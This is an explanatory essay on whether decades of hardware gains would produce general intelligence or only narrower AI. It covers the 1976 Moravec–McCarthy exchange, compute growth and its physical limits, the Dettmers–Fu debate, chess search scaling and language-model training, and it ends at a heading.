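# Would Moore's Law-style hardware gains produce general intelligence, or only better narrow AI?

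## The claim that faster computers are not enough

Computers have become faster and cheaper in every decade since the 1950s, and some researchers have concluded that powerful enough hardware will lead to a machine as broadly capable as a person. Others reply that even thirty years of large hardware gains might produce only better special-purpose programs, because general intelligence depends on ideas that faster chips do not supply. If they are right, the technology is harder to forecast, because engineers can extrapolate chip prices with some confidence but have no comparable trend for predicting when new ideas will arrive.

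Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for any steady exponential gain in computing. Shoppers saw its effects in the price of calculators. Hans Moravec's *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) charts the price of a four-function model falling from $1,000 in 1966 to $200 in 1970 and $5 in 1976. Training is the process of changing a program's internal numbers in response to examples until its answers improve. For example, an email service trains a spam filter on messages that users have marked as junk, and the filter then catches junk that nobody has marked.

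Narrow AI performs well in one domain but cannot carry its skill to others. A navigation app, for example, can find the quickest route across a city but cannot help with a tax return. General intelligence is the ability of one system to do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. An ordinary office worker can settle a billing dispute in the afternoon and learn the rules of an unfamiliar card game that evening.

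John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the field its name, described a more specialised example of a narrow program in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). MYCIN, a program from 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and recommended treatments. Within its limits, it outperformed medical students and practising doctors. It had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, hospitals, death or recovery. McCarthy thought that intelligence consists of many mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood, and that a program could perform impressively on any task that required only those. If he was right, narrowness comes from missing knowledge, and a faster machine would only have let MYCIN reach the same diagnosis sooner.

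### The argument in steps

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, put the case bluntly in a post that the writer William Hertling (2016) quoted in order to dispute it. Nobody understands how general learning works, Zuckerberg wrote, and until somebody does, "throwing all the machine power in the world at it" will not produce a machine with the full range of human abilities. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

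1. Hardware is an input. A faster chip runs a given program sooner, or runs a larger version of it in the same time. Somebody still has to find the right program.
2. When hardware gains improved AI in the past, they improved it one task at a time.
3. General intelligence needs ideas that nobody has yet found.
4. Faster chips do not supply those ideas, and nothing guarantees that researchers will find them within any given period.
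5. So thirty years of large hardware gains may bring only narrow advances.

Hardly anyone disputes that hardware is only an input. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier went further in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, where he complained of a reverse Moore's law in which software grows slower and more bloated as processors speed up, until it has used up the gain. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved, but held that software's core techniques had not kept pace with hardware.

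The history of computer chess is the best support for the "one task at a time" premise, because extra speed made two winning machines better at chess and nothing else. In March 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against strong human players. It ran on a machine about twenty times as fast as earlier chess computers (Moravec, 1978, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*). Twenty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but it could not recognise a photograph of a chess piece (Albanie, 2025, *Reflections on 2025*).

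The premise describes most of the field's history, but it fits the last few years much less well, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a law. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the 2026 report of Stanford's AI100 study, said that since 2021 powerful general-purpose AI tools had gone from speculation to everyday reality. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report* that the panel credited the main advances of those years to scaling, which means building AI with ever more computation and data. On this account, scaling improved tools that people use for many tasks.

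The argument then depends mostly on the claim that ideas are missing, and the evidence for that is indirect. Researchers tried for decades to build general intelligence and failed, but they would also have failed if their ideas were adequate and their computers too weak. One version of the argument relies instead on how little anyone knows about how brains form memories, but this matters only if a machine has to work like a brain. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen allowed three routes to the necessary software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. Ignorance of the brain blocks the first route, but it is much weaker evidence against the third.

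The fourth step also relies on the unstated assumption that researchers' computers do not affect how quickly they find ideas. Moravec denied this in 1976.

### Three claims of different strength

People who say that faster computers are not enough may be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others. They often use evidence for one claim to defend another.

The mildest claim is that hardware is not sufficient by itself, and hardware optimists agree. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil expected a personal computer of 2040 to be able to simulate a society of 10,000 brains, but he granted that raw speed and memory would not be enough on their own. Hertling doubted that any knowledgeable person believed Moore's law would "spontaneously create AI". To refute the claim, someone would have to obtain general intelligence from an existing method by changing only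 the amount of computation.

Some writers think existing methods would fail that test at any scale. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a hundred years of improvements to the basic architecture of current AI will not produce general intelligence, just as improving aeroplanes would not have put people in orbit. That took rockets, which work on different principles. Benzon (2026), in *The compute theory of everything*, calls computation necessary but not sufficient and considers large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, a limited architecture. He wants systems that combine such networks with step-by-step symbolic reasoning. A survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, found similar doubts in early 2025. TechSpot reported that 76% thought adding computing power and data to current models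 was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to general intelligence. According to The Decoder, the accompanying panel report listed what the systems lacked: long-term planning, continual learning (acquiring new skills during use without losing old ones) and a structured memory for episodes.

The survey question was only about scaling up current approaches, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect researchers to find whatever else is needed within ten years.

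A much bolder claim is that faster hardware and ordinary research will not produce general intelligence within thirty years. Ordinary research here means steady improvement in algorithms, data and engineering, without a conceptual revolution. Allen's article made a similar forecast when it put human-level AI beyond 2045. A general system built by these means within the thirty years would refute the claim. Without such a system, the claim would become less likely if individual systems handled a wider range of tasks each year through routine improvements, and more likely if their range stopped widening while their budgets kept growing.

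Recent evidence mostly leans against the thirty-year claim. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the distribution of prime numbers, as well as proofs separating major classes in complexity theory and a candidate framework for quantum gravity. Ten years earlier, Zuckerberg had described general learning as perhaps the most important unsolved problem of the millennium. The AI-assisted results, which run from number theory to physics, are far broader than anything MYCIN or Deep Blue could do, but they all belong to formal science, and people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. The AI100 panel thinks scaling is running short of good new data and that computation for the largest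 models costs too much. It expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. This supports those who say ideas matter, though better algorithms are what ordinary research produces.

The most radical claim is that computers were good enough for general intelligence long ago and only the programs were missing. Taken literally, this means that a suitable program for an old computer exists. Running a general intelligence on a machine from the 1970s would confirm that, but failing to find such a program could never refute it. The claim becomes testable if it is about what actually held researchers back. In that case, giving them more computing power without better understanding should have changed little. A simple method that overtakes cleverer ones once it has more computation counts against this version of the claim. Albanie, for example,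 had spent months at Oxford designing specialised structures for computer vision when, in early 2021, a simple system beat his approach because its builders had radically increased the computation used to train it.

Someone can accept some of these three claims and reject others. Hertling accepted that hardware alone creates nothing, but argued in the same post that hardware was the main constraint. He wrote that the largest supercomputers had simulated about 1% of a brain at a ten-thousandth of normal speed, which left them a factor of a million short of simulating a whole brain at normal speed.

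### Moravec and McCarthy in 1976

Moravec had arrived at the same factor forty years earlier by a different method, in an essay dated 12 May 1976. He was then a doctoral student working on computer vision at Stanford's AI laboratory, which McCarthy directed. He thought the field had mistaken a lack of computing power for a lack of understanding. He compared the PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories, with the human nervous system in two ways.

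Moravec's first comparison used vision. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, such as picking out edges. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second. On these figures, human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second on million-pixel pictures. A PDP-10 running carefully hand-written code needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of at least 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec then reduced the figure to about 100,000, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

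For the whole brain he used information theory. He defined the compute power of a device as the information in its changes of state per unit of time. If a device can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, then

compute power = log₂(N) / t bits per second.

Moravec put the computing power of a PDP-10 at no more than about 10⁷ bits per second. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change once a millisecond. That gives 2 to the power of 40 billion possible states and a computing power of 40 × 10¹² bits per second. By these figures the brain is a few million times as powerful as the PDP-10, a ratio Moravec gave as about a million. The measure is crude because it counts how many states a device can reach and ignores whether reaching them accomplishes anything, so a generator of random noise would score well. The estimate also assumed,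 as Moravec openly stated, that brains do not store or process information in some more compact chemical form.

He had a separate reason to think the ideas would not be hard to find. Evolution had produced intelligence by blind trial and error in several independent lines of animals, including octopuses, birds and mammals. He compared AI research to early attempts at flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, and inventors with weak engines found it very difficult, but "with enough power anything will fly". Aerodynamics was easiest to refine once people had clumsy aeroplanes to experiment with. AI researchers with more computing power could likewise test rival schemes that were impractical on a PDP-10. He added that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and needed only faster machines.

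Hertling later used the same analogy, and his version exposes a weakness in it. He wrote that the Wright brothers succeeded because engines had improved, while the principles of aerodynamics were already well understood. The sceptics question whether anyone understands the corresponding principles of intelligence.

McCarthy's reply, *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), survives in a computer file dated 29 May, seventeen days after the essay. He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence "with even a billion times the present processing power", a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He also thought that existing computers, with good enough programs, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. Both opinions follow from the belief that AI was limited by its programs. But he conceded that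 the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power Moravec proposes".

He gave no reason for the concession, but a plausible one is that the first program that works is unlikely to be the most efficient. Forecasters want to know which path people will take, so knowing the smallest machine that could in principle suffice is of little use to them. The two men agreed more on the practical question than their opening positions suggest.

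McCarthy and Moravec disagreed about brute force. McCarthy called Moravec's statement about known solutions "simply false" and used Moravec's own numbers to argue against it. If vision takes a thousand simple operations per picture at 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 should fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the newer KL-10, the job would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. McCarthy concluded that if a brute-force solution existed, Moravec could already demonstrate it on one picture, though slowly.

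The best objection in the exchange is that a lack of speed delays an answer but cannot explain why nobody has a program that would eventually give one. Moravec's remarks about experiment suggest a response, that a researcher who waits two days for each result will try few programs and may never reach the good one. But that defends computing power as an aid to discovery, which is different from saying that the solutions were already known. Moravec nevertheless kept the sentence about brute force in his 1978 version, where he also accused the field of having swept the power shortage "under the rug", partly for fear of losing its funding.

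The disputed millionfold gain is about twenty doublings (2²⁰), which take thirty years at eighteen months each. The price trend in Moravec's essay, a tenfold fall every five years, is almost exactly the same pace. He hoped to reach a millionfold gain in ten years only because he expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the first five and planned to link many cheap processors together. At the ordinary pace, he and McCarthy were arguing about whether thirty years of hardware progress would produce general intelligence.

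McCarthy returned to the question in the 2007 article, just after those thirty years had ended. He wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". Those computers belonged to the generation Moravec had found a million times too slow, and this time McCarthy made no concession about the shortest path. He reported that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, so nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come. The achievements he listed, grandmaster chess and a telephone system that recognised spoken flight numbers, were narrow. Common sense remained the area where AI was furthest from people.

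The first thirty years were a poor test of Moravec's view, although they went much as the sceptics would have expected. Moravec later said, in an account Albanie retells, that the typical AI researcher from about 1960 to 1990 used a machine that executed roughly a million instructions a second, because funding kept individual research computers small while the number of researchers grew. Much of the gain in hardware did not reach them until the 1990s. Moravec had also raised his 1976 estimate of the brain's computation about a hundredfold.

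## How much computation thirty years of hardware gains would add

Moravec's millionfold gain in thirty years assumes that computing power doubles every eighteen months. At Moore's own pace of a doubling every two years, the gain over the same period is about 33,000 times, a thirtieth as much. Forecasts also diverge because people use the name "Moore's law" for at least four quantities:

- transistor density, the number of transistors on a given area of chip, which is closest to what Moore observed
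- energy per operation, the electricity that a chip uses for one step of computation
- price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys
- training compute, the total computation that goes into training one AI model, which researchers count in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers)

These improved together for decades, but they can improve separately. A company that buys twice as many of the same chips doubles its training compute without any advance in chipmaking. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, Moore's law has already stalled by some measures of chip performance and will soon reach physical limits by others.

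### How fast each quantity grows

Density has a long and smooth record. The forum post *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* follows the most advanced chips over fifty years, during which density rose more than 30 million times. That is almost 25 doublings, or one every two years. (The post itself describes the trend as a doubling every two and a half years, which would give only a millionfold gain.) More recent data show the pace dropping. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, compared the number of transistors on processors from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years. Moore's law is "definitely slowing", wrote Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*

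Energy per operation has fallen about a millionfold. According to Physics World, switching an older stand-alone transistor takes nanojoules (billionths of a joule), while switching one on a modern chip takes femtojoules (millionths of a nanojoule). Total electricity use by computers has still risen, because the amount of computation has grown faster than efficiency.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4 a year over the last decade.

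### Thirty years of compounding

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year grows by a factor of g³⁰ in thirty years. If it doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(30/d) over the same period.

| Pace | Doubling time | Gain in 10 years | Gain in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times a year | 2.6 years | 14 times | 2,600 times |
| Doubling every two years | 2 years | 32 times | 33,000 times |
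| 1.5 times a year | 1.7 years | 58 times | 190,000 times |
| Doubling every eighteen months | 1.5 years | 100 times | 1 million times |

Small differences in the yearly rate matter a lot over thirty years. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $5,200 by then if price-performance grew 1.5 times a year, but about $380,000 if it grew 1.3 times. The slower rate is a reasonable assumption for anyone who expects the recent slowdown to last, because 1.5 is an average over sixty years that include the best decades of chipmaking.

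Training compute has grown much faster than any rate in the table. If it quadruples every year, it doubles every six months and grows 33,000-fold in seven and a half years. At fivefold growth a year, the same gain would take about six and a half years.

At the lower of these rates, each year of growth equals four years of Moore's law, so the last decade equaled forty. Computation grew about a million times (4¹⁰) over that decade, as much as Moravec had hoped for. In 2012, AlexNet, an image-recognition program trained on graphics chips, showed how much such chips could do for AI. If the largest runs grew at the same rate from then until 2026, their computation doubled 28 times, equal to fifty-six years of Moore's law.

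Over the last decade, the largest models gained more computation than thirty years of Moore's law would add, so their progress offers some evidence of what those hardware gains would do for AI. The comparison is imperfect because the extra computation went to a few companies that could pay for it. Thirty years of cheaper chips would also give it to small laboratories and individual researchers, who could then run experiments that only the richest companies can afford today.

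### Where the growth in training compute came from

The computation in a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × fraction of that speed achieved × duration.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they run at 20% of their top speed for 10⁷ seconds, or almost four months, they perform 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company could raise that total by buying more or better chips, or by running them closer to their top speed or for longer.

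Most of the growth in computation over the last decade came from spending more on hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while computation per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give 3.75 a year, close to the observed factor of 4. Spending accounts for about 70% of the combined growth and better chips for about 30%, measured on a logarithmic scale because the two factors multiply.

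On these figures, longer runs and busier chips contributed little, because they account only for the difference between 3.75 and 4. That is about 7% a year, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Longer runs also cannot sustain growth indefinitely. Extending a four-month run to a year triples the computation only once, and a model trained for several years would be built on outdated chips and methods by the time it was finished.

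### Limits from physics

Chipmakers lost their easiest source of gains in the mid-2000s, when Dennard scaling ended. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, had worked out in the 1970s why smaller transistors could run faster without overheating the chip. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. Making every dimension k times smaller cuts C by a factor of k, and engineers can then cut V and raise f by the same factor. The transistor's power and area both fall by a factor of k², so each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before.

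This worked until engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current when they are supposed to be off. Raising the speed further would have overheated the chips, so manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. New Space Economy's *The long tug of war between computing power and energy* (2026) describes two drawbacks. One is that many programs do not divide neatly among cores. According to Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work can run in parallel on n cores, the program speeds up by a factor of

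1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 95% of a program's work can run in parallel, a thousand cores make it only about 20 times faster. A chip may also hold more transistors than its power supply can switch at once, so some, called dark silicon, have to stay off. The limits on parallel work affected AI less than most software, because training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. That work divides well among the thousands of simple cores in a graphics processor, or GPU.

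Volkan Gurses surveyed these trends for MIT Technology Review in October 2026. Introducing the article in the magazine's *The Download* (2026), Gurses wrote that the easy gains from shrinking transistors have stalled and that the industry is turning to "brute force" by building ever-bigger data centres. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), the article found that Moore's law has slowed, Dennard scaling has ended, and growth in computations per joule, described by Koomey's law, has begun to slow. Growth in the density of magnetic storage is now very slow, and growth in the capacity of optical fibre is flattening.

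These laws describe what engineers have managed to build, and the limits that physics sets are much further away. The article put the gap between current and theoretical computing speed at about 35 orders of magnitude, though it considered this gap the hardest to close. Energy is where today's chips are nearest to the limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

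E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's chips use less than a million times as much, which leaves fewer than twenty doublings of efficiency. If efficiency doubled every eighteen months, conventional chips would reach Landauer's limit within thirty years.

Engineers may find ways around this limit. Reversible logic avoids erasing bits, so the limit doesn't apply to it. Cooling the chip lowers the limit, but refrigeration also takes energy. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that flips using about five times the minimum energy. It works at −269°C, and the energy used for cooling offsets much of its claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips. Physics therefore allows another thirty years of large gains, but much of that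 improvement would have to come from designs that are still experimental.

### Limits from power and money

If chips stopped improving, companies could still build larger data centres, but they would soon run short of electricity. If the energy per operation stayed constant, a company that now trains in a one-gigawatt data centre would need 33 terawatts to do a training run 33,000 times as large in the same time, about nine times the world's average electricity generation. MIT Technology Review reported that companies are already adding computing capacity faster than the grid can supply power.

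The same article reported that six of the largest data-centre operators will spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice the record they set in 2025. If that sum grew 2.5-fold each year, it would exceed the world's annual economic output within six years.

Spending drove most of the last decade's growth in computation, but growth over the next thirty years would depend mainly on better chips. Spending can multiply computation only a few more times, while price-performance can keep compounding as long as engineers keep improving the chips. If yearly investment rises 2.5 times in each of the next two years, to about $4.4 trillion, and then stays level, it multiplies computation by about six over the thirty years. Over the same period, price-performance gains multiply computation by 190,000 if chips improve 1.5 times a year, or by 2,600 if they improve 1.3 times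 a year.

How soon the limits will affect AI is uncertain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, thought shortages of data or energy could plausibly slow progress before 2030. They also thought progress might continue at its current rate, or accelerate if AI began to speed up AI research.

### Dettmers and Fu on whether hardware has hit a wall

Sceptics usually accept that hardware will improve greatly but deny that this will be enough. Tim Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and works at the Allen Institute for AI, instead denies that the improvement will come. Dettmers (2025) made this case in a December post on artificial general intelligence (AGI) called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*.

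A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and Dettmers argues that the resources needed to fetch them grow with the square of the distance. This is why a large memory on a chip is slower than a small one right beside the arithmetic circuits. Smaller transistors help arithmetic much more than fetching, so designers now give almost all of a chip's area to memory. He wrote that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but that its memory could not supply numbers fast enough to make that speed useful.

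He then argued that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added features that each give a one-time boost, such as faster memory, specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, and shorter number formats. A 4-bit number takes up a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, so a chip can fetch and multiply more numbers in the same time. Dettmers thinks that no such features are left and that any further change would gain speed only by sacrificing memory, or the reverse. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

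He claims that steady progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources. While chips improved exponentially, companies could pay for that progress with modest increases in spending. Without better chips, spending itself has to grow exponentially, and he thought scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He did not expect a better design to compensate, because he considers the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, close to the best that physics allows.

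Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, replied within days. He is also a vice-president at the AI company Together AI, where he leads research on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepted that the constraints are real but argued that today's systems are far from reaching them. Leading training runs, such as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and the figure is often below 10% when finished models answer users. He also pointed to training with 4-bit numbers as a gain not yet exploited. He added that existing models reflect what older chips could do, because clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had not yet produced any models. The two men repeated their positions in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*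 (2026).

The 20% figure gives some support to both of them. It leaves room for improvement, but chips often sit idle waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. The room is also limited, because perfect use of every chip would give a one-time fivefold increase in a training run's output, equal to about fourteen months of growth in training compute at the recent rate.

NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that the company's 4-bit format trains a large language model 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit numbers do and triples the peak speed at which a finished model produces answers. Converting DeepSeek-R1 to this format lowered its scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning by one point each. These are a vendor's own numbers, but they support Fu's view that the gain is available. They also fit Dettmers's description of a single boost, since engineers can halve a 4-bit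 format only twice more before they reach one bit. The gain also depends on which 4-bit format engineers choose, because a rival format needed 36% more training data to reach the same error, which would cancel much of a near-doubling in speed.

The newer chips show gains of the same kind. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *Jensen Math Changes Every Year* that Nvidia's B300 can do over 50% more 4-bit computation than the B200. The firm also warns that product names can mislead. Nvidia calls its first Vera Rubin rack NVL144, although it holds 72 GPU packages, the same number as the earlier NVL72. Progress looks fast when measured in 4-bit operations but may look much slower when measured in operations of a fixed length. The 4-bit count is more relevant for AI as long as models still work well with such short numbers, but switching to ever shorter formats cannot keep raising the count.

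Dettmers's claim that GPUs peaked in 2018 is hard to test against Genewein and colleagues' estimate of 1.5 times a year, because a sixty-year average could hide several flat years. A better objection to Dettmers's claim is that chipmakers have often relied on one-time gains. According to the forum post on density, the trend continued through large changes in chip design and through many years of delay in new manufacturing machines. Recent features each gave a single boost, but that does not show that engineers have run out of new ones.

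Dettmers's conclusion about general intelligence also depends on general intelligence needing more computation than the hardware limit allows, and the facts about memory and number formats do not show how much it needs. His definition is also demanding because it includes economically useful physical work. A system that could do every office task but could not control a robot would not count.

Spending in 2026 is consistent with both men's views. Fu would expect companies to keep investing because larger clusters are still worth the money, and Dettmers would expect costs to soar because chips no longer improve. AI results are a better test of Dettmers's forecast that scaling is nearly over. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.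 Better methods and more computation both contributed to such results, so they do not show that GPUs are still improving. But AI progress did not stop in the first year of the two-year period that Dettmers allowed, which ends in December 2027.

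## How computation becomes skill at one task, and then at many

Extra computation improves a program only if the program has a way to use it. Chess programs have had one since 1949, when the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined a design that most of them still follow. The program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. A faster computer lets it look further ahead.

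### How far ahead a chess program can look

Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the chips for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov. Hsu (1999) explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the program works backwards from the last positions it reaches. On the computer's turn, a position has the value of the best position the computer can move to. On the opponent's turn, a position has the value of the next position that is worst for the computer, because the opponent will choose that one.

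Suppose the computer can move either its queen or its rook. If it moves the queen, the opponent can leave it either three pawns ahead or five behind. If it moves the rook, the opponent can leave it either one pawn ahead or level. Since the opponent will pick the worse result for the computer, the queen move is worth −5 and the rook move 0. The computer therefore moves its rook.

Chess has far too many positions for a computer to follow every line to the end of the game and score it as a win, a draw or a loss. A chess program therefore stops at some depth and estimates who is ahead with an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by features such as the pieces each side has left.

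Chess programmers call a move by one player a ply. If each position leads to b others that the program has to examine, then looking d plies ahead takes

positions = b^d, so d = log(positions) / log(b).

Depth therefore grows only with the logarithm of computation. A player usually has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined all of them would gain fewer than two plies from a thousand times as much computation. Programs search deeper with alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as one strong reply shows that it is bad. If one reply wins the queen, for example, the program can ignore the opponent's other replies.

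At best, pruning cuts the effective value of b from 35 to its square root, about 6. A thousand times more computation then adds log(1,000)/log(6) = 3.9 plies, or about two moves by each player. Hsu gives almost the same figure. Thirty years of Moore's law, a gain of about 33,000 times, would add just under six plies.

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or almost 40 billion in the three minutes it had for a move. It could generally look about 12 plies ahead, and up to 40 along lines where each move forced the next.

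Better algorithms can improve play as much as deeper search. A program that stops in the middle of an exchange of pieces will misjudge who is ahead, so programmers added quiescence search, which follows captures until none is worth making. This makes the program examine two to four times as many positions. But in an early measurement that Hsu cites, it improved play as much as searching four plies deeper, which would otherwise have required a computer up to a thousand times as fast.

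### Chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line

Chess players measure skill by Elo ratings. If one player is d points ahead of another, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In chess ratings, a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. In a 2018 blog post, Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, noted that the ratings of chess programs had risen in a remarkably straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power grew exponentially. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes similarly regular progress from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008, when the testers introduced new hardware and a much better program at the same time.

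Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs' computing power grew by a factor of about 100 million over that period, and their ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. At that rate, thirty years of Moore's law would add about 1,090 points, roughly the gap between a good club player and Kasparov. The study also found fairly steady gains in other narrow tasks, with each tenfold increase adding 246 points in Go and improving three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree.

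Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten. The Princeton post treats the straight line as evidence of sharply diminishing returns, but that conclusion depends on measuring skill in Elo points rather than odds. Ten times the computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies a program's odds against the same opponent by four. Steady Elo gains were enough to take programs from novice level to far beyond any human.

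It is harder to say how much of the progress came from hardware. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings. But programs improved over the same years as computers, so part of that correlation may reflect better software.

The forum post *Measuring hardware overhang* describes an experiment that better separates hardware gains from software gains. In 10,000 games, Stockfish 8, a leading modern chess program, played against slowed-down versions of itself and older programs. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 with the computing power of a 486, a desktop processor from 1994. The post estimates that better software was worth two to three orders of magnitude of computation, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

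So McCarthy's claim that existing computers were fast enough, if only people knew how to program them, was true of chess by 1994. But Stockfish's programmers developed it on much faster machines. According to the post, modern software also has less of an advantage on very slow computers, where no algorithm can do much.

### Why Deep Blue could play only chess

Hsu's team built the rules of chess into Deep Blue's chips. One circuit generated legal moves, and another scored positions by a set of weighted features. The team could adjust each feature's weight, and did so between games in 1997, but every feature was specific to chess.

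Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games of their 1996 match, but he then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed was not enough and made chess knowledge the first priority for the new chip. More work on the software could have made the 1997 machine two to four times as fast, but the team worked on chess knowledge instead.

The search method is more general than the machine. It works for any two-player game with clear rules, as long as somebody supplies those rules and a good way to score positions. Some games are harder to search than others. After one move by each player, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000. Most office work is harder to fit into this form than either game. Someone answering a customer's complaint, for example, has no list of legal moves and no agreed way to score the result.

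In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation, such as search and learning, eventually do better than programs built on researchers' own knowledge. He drew this conclusion from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where building in that knowledge had helped at first.

Deep Blue only partly fits this account, because its builders added chess knowledge as well as speed. *Measuring hardware overhang* interprets Sutton's essay as claiming that clever algorithms matter by a factor of two or less, but finds a factor at least fifty times larger for chess. However, Sutton mainly objected to building in knowledge about a particular subject, and his argument is compatible with better general algorithms.

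Learning removes the need for people to write the evaluation function. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to score positions by playing against itself, and the same method worked for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind still had to train a separate network for each game, and each network played only the game it was trained on.

### Training one network on many kinds of text

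Large language models became broader because developers trained a single network on material from many fields. The training goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers collect text from many sources, such as novels, textbooks, court rulings, computer programs and online discussions. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model reads a passage and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It is a neural network, a large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.
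3. The training software looks up the token that actually came next and calculates the error, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. If p was 25%, the error is 1.39, and if p was 50%, it is 0.69. The average over many tokens is the model's prediction error, L.
4. The software adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and then moves on to more text.

The fourth step uses gradient descent. For each parameter w, the software works out the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how quickly the error would change if w increased. It then replaces w with

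w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If increasing w would raise the error, w goes down, and if it would lower the error, w goes up. Nobody decides which skill a parameter should serve.

Predicting text is a single task, but doing it well takes many skills because people write about almost everything. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a model has to multiply. A model that can translate is better at predicting an English sentence that follows its French version, and a model that has kept track of the clues is better at predicting the last chapter of a detective story. Deep Blue's engineers had to supply the rules of chess, but a language model can learn them from written records of games, because those records hardly ever contain illegal moves.

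A model can also reduce its error by memorising. This works for common sums, but there are too many possible sums to store them all. A general procedure for adding takes up less of the network and works on sums that were not in the training text. Gradient descent doesn't always find such a procedure, so only tests of the finished model can show how general its skills are.

### A formula for prediction error

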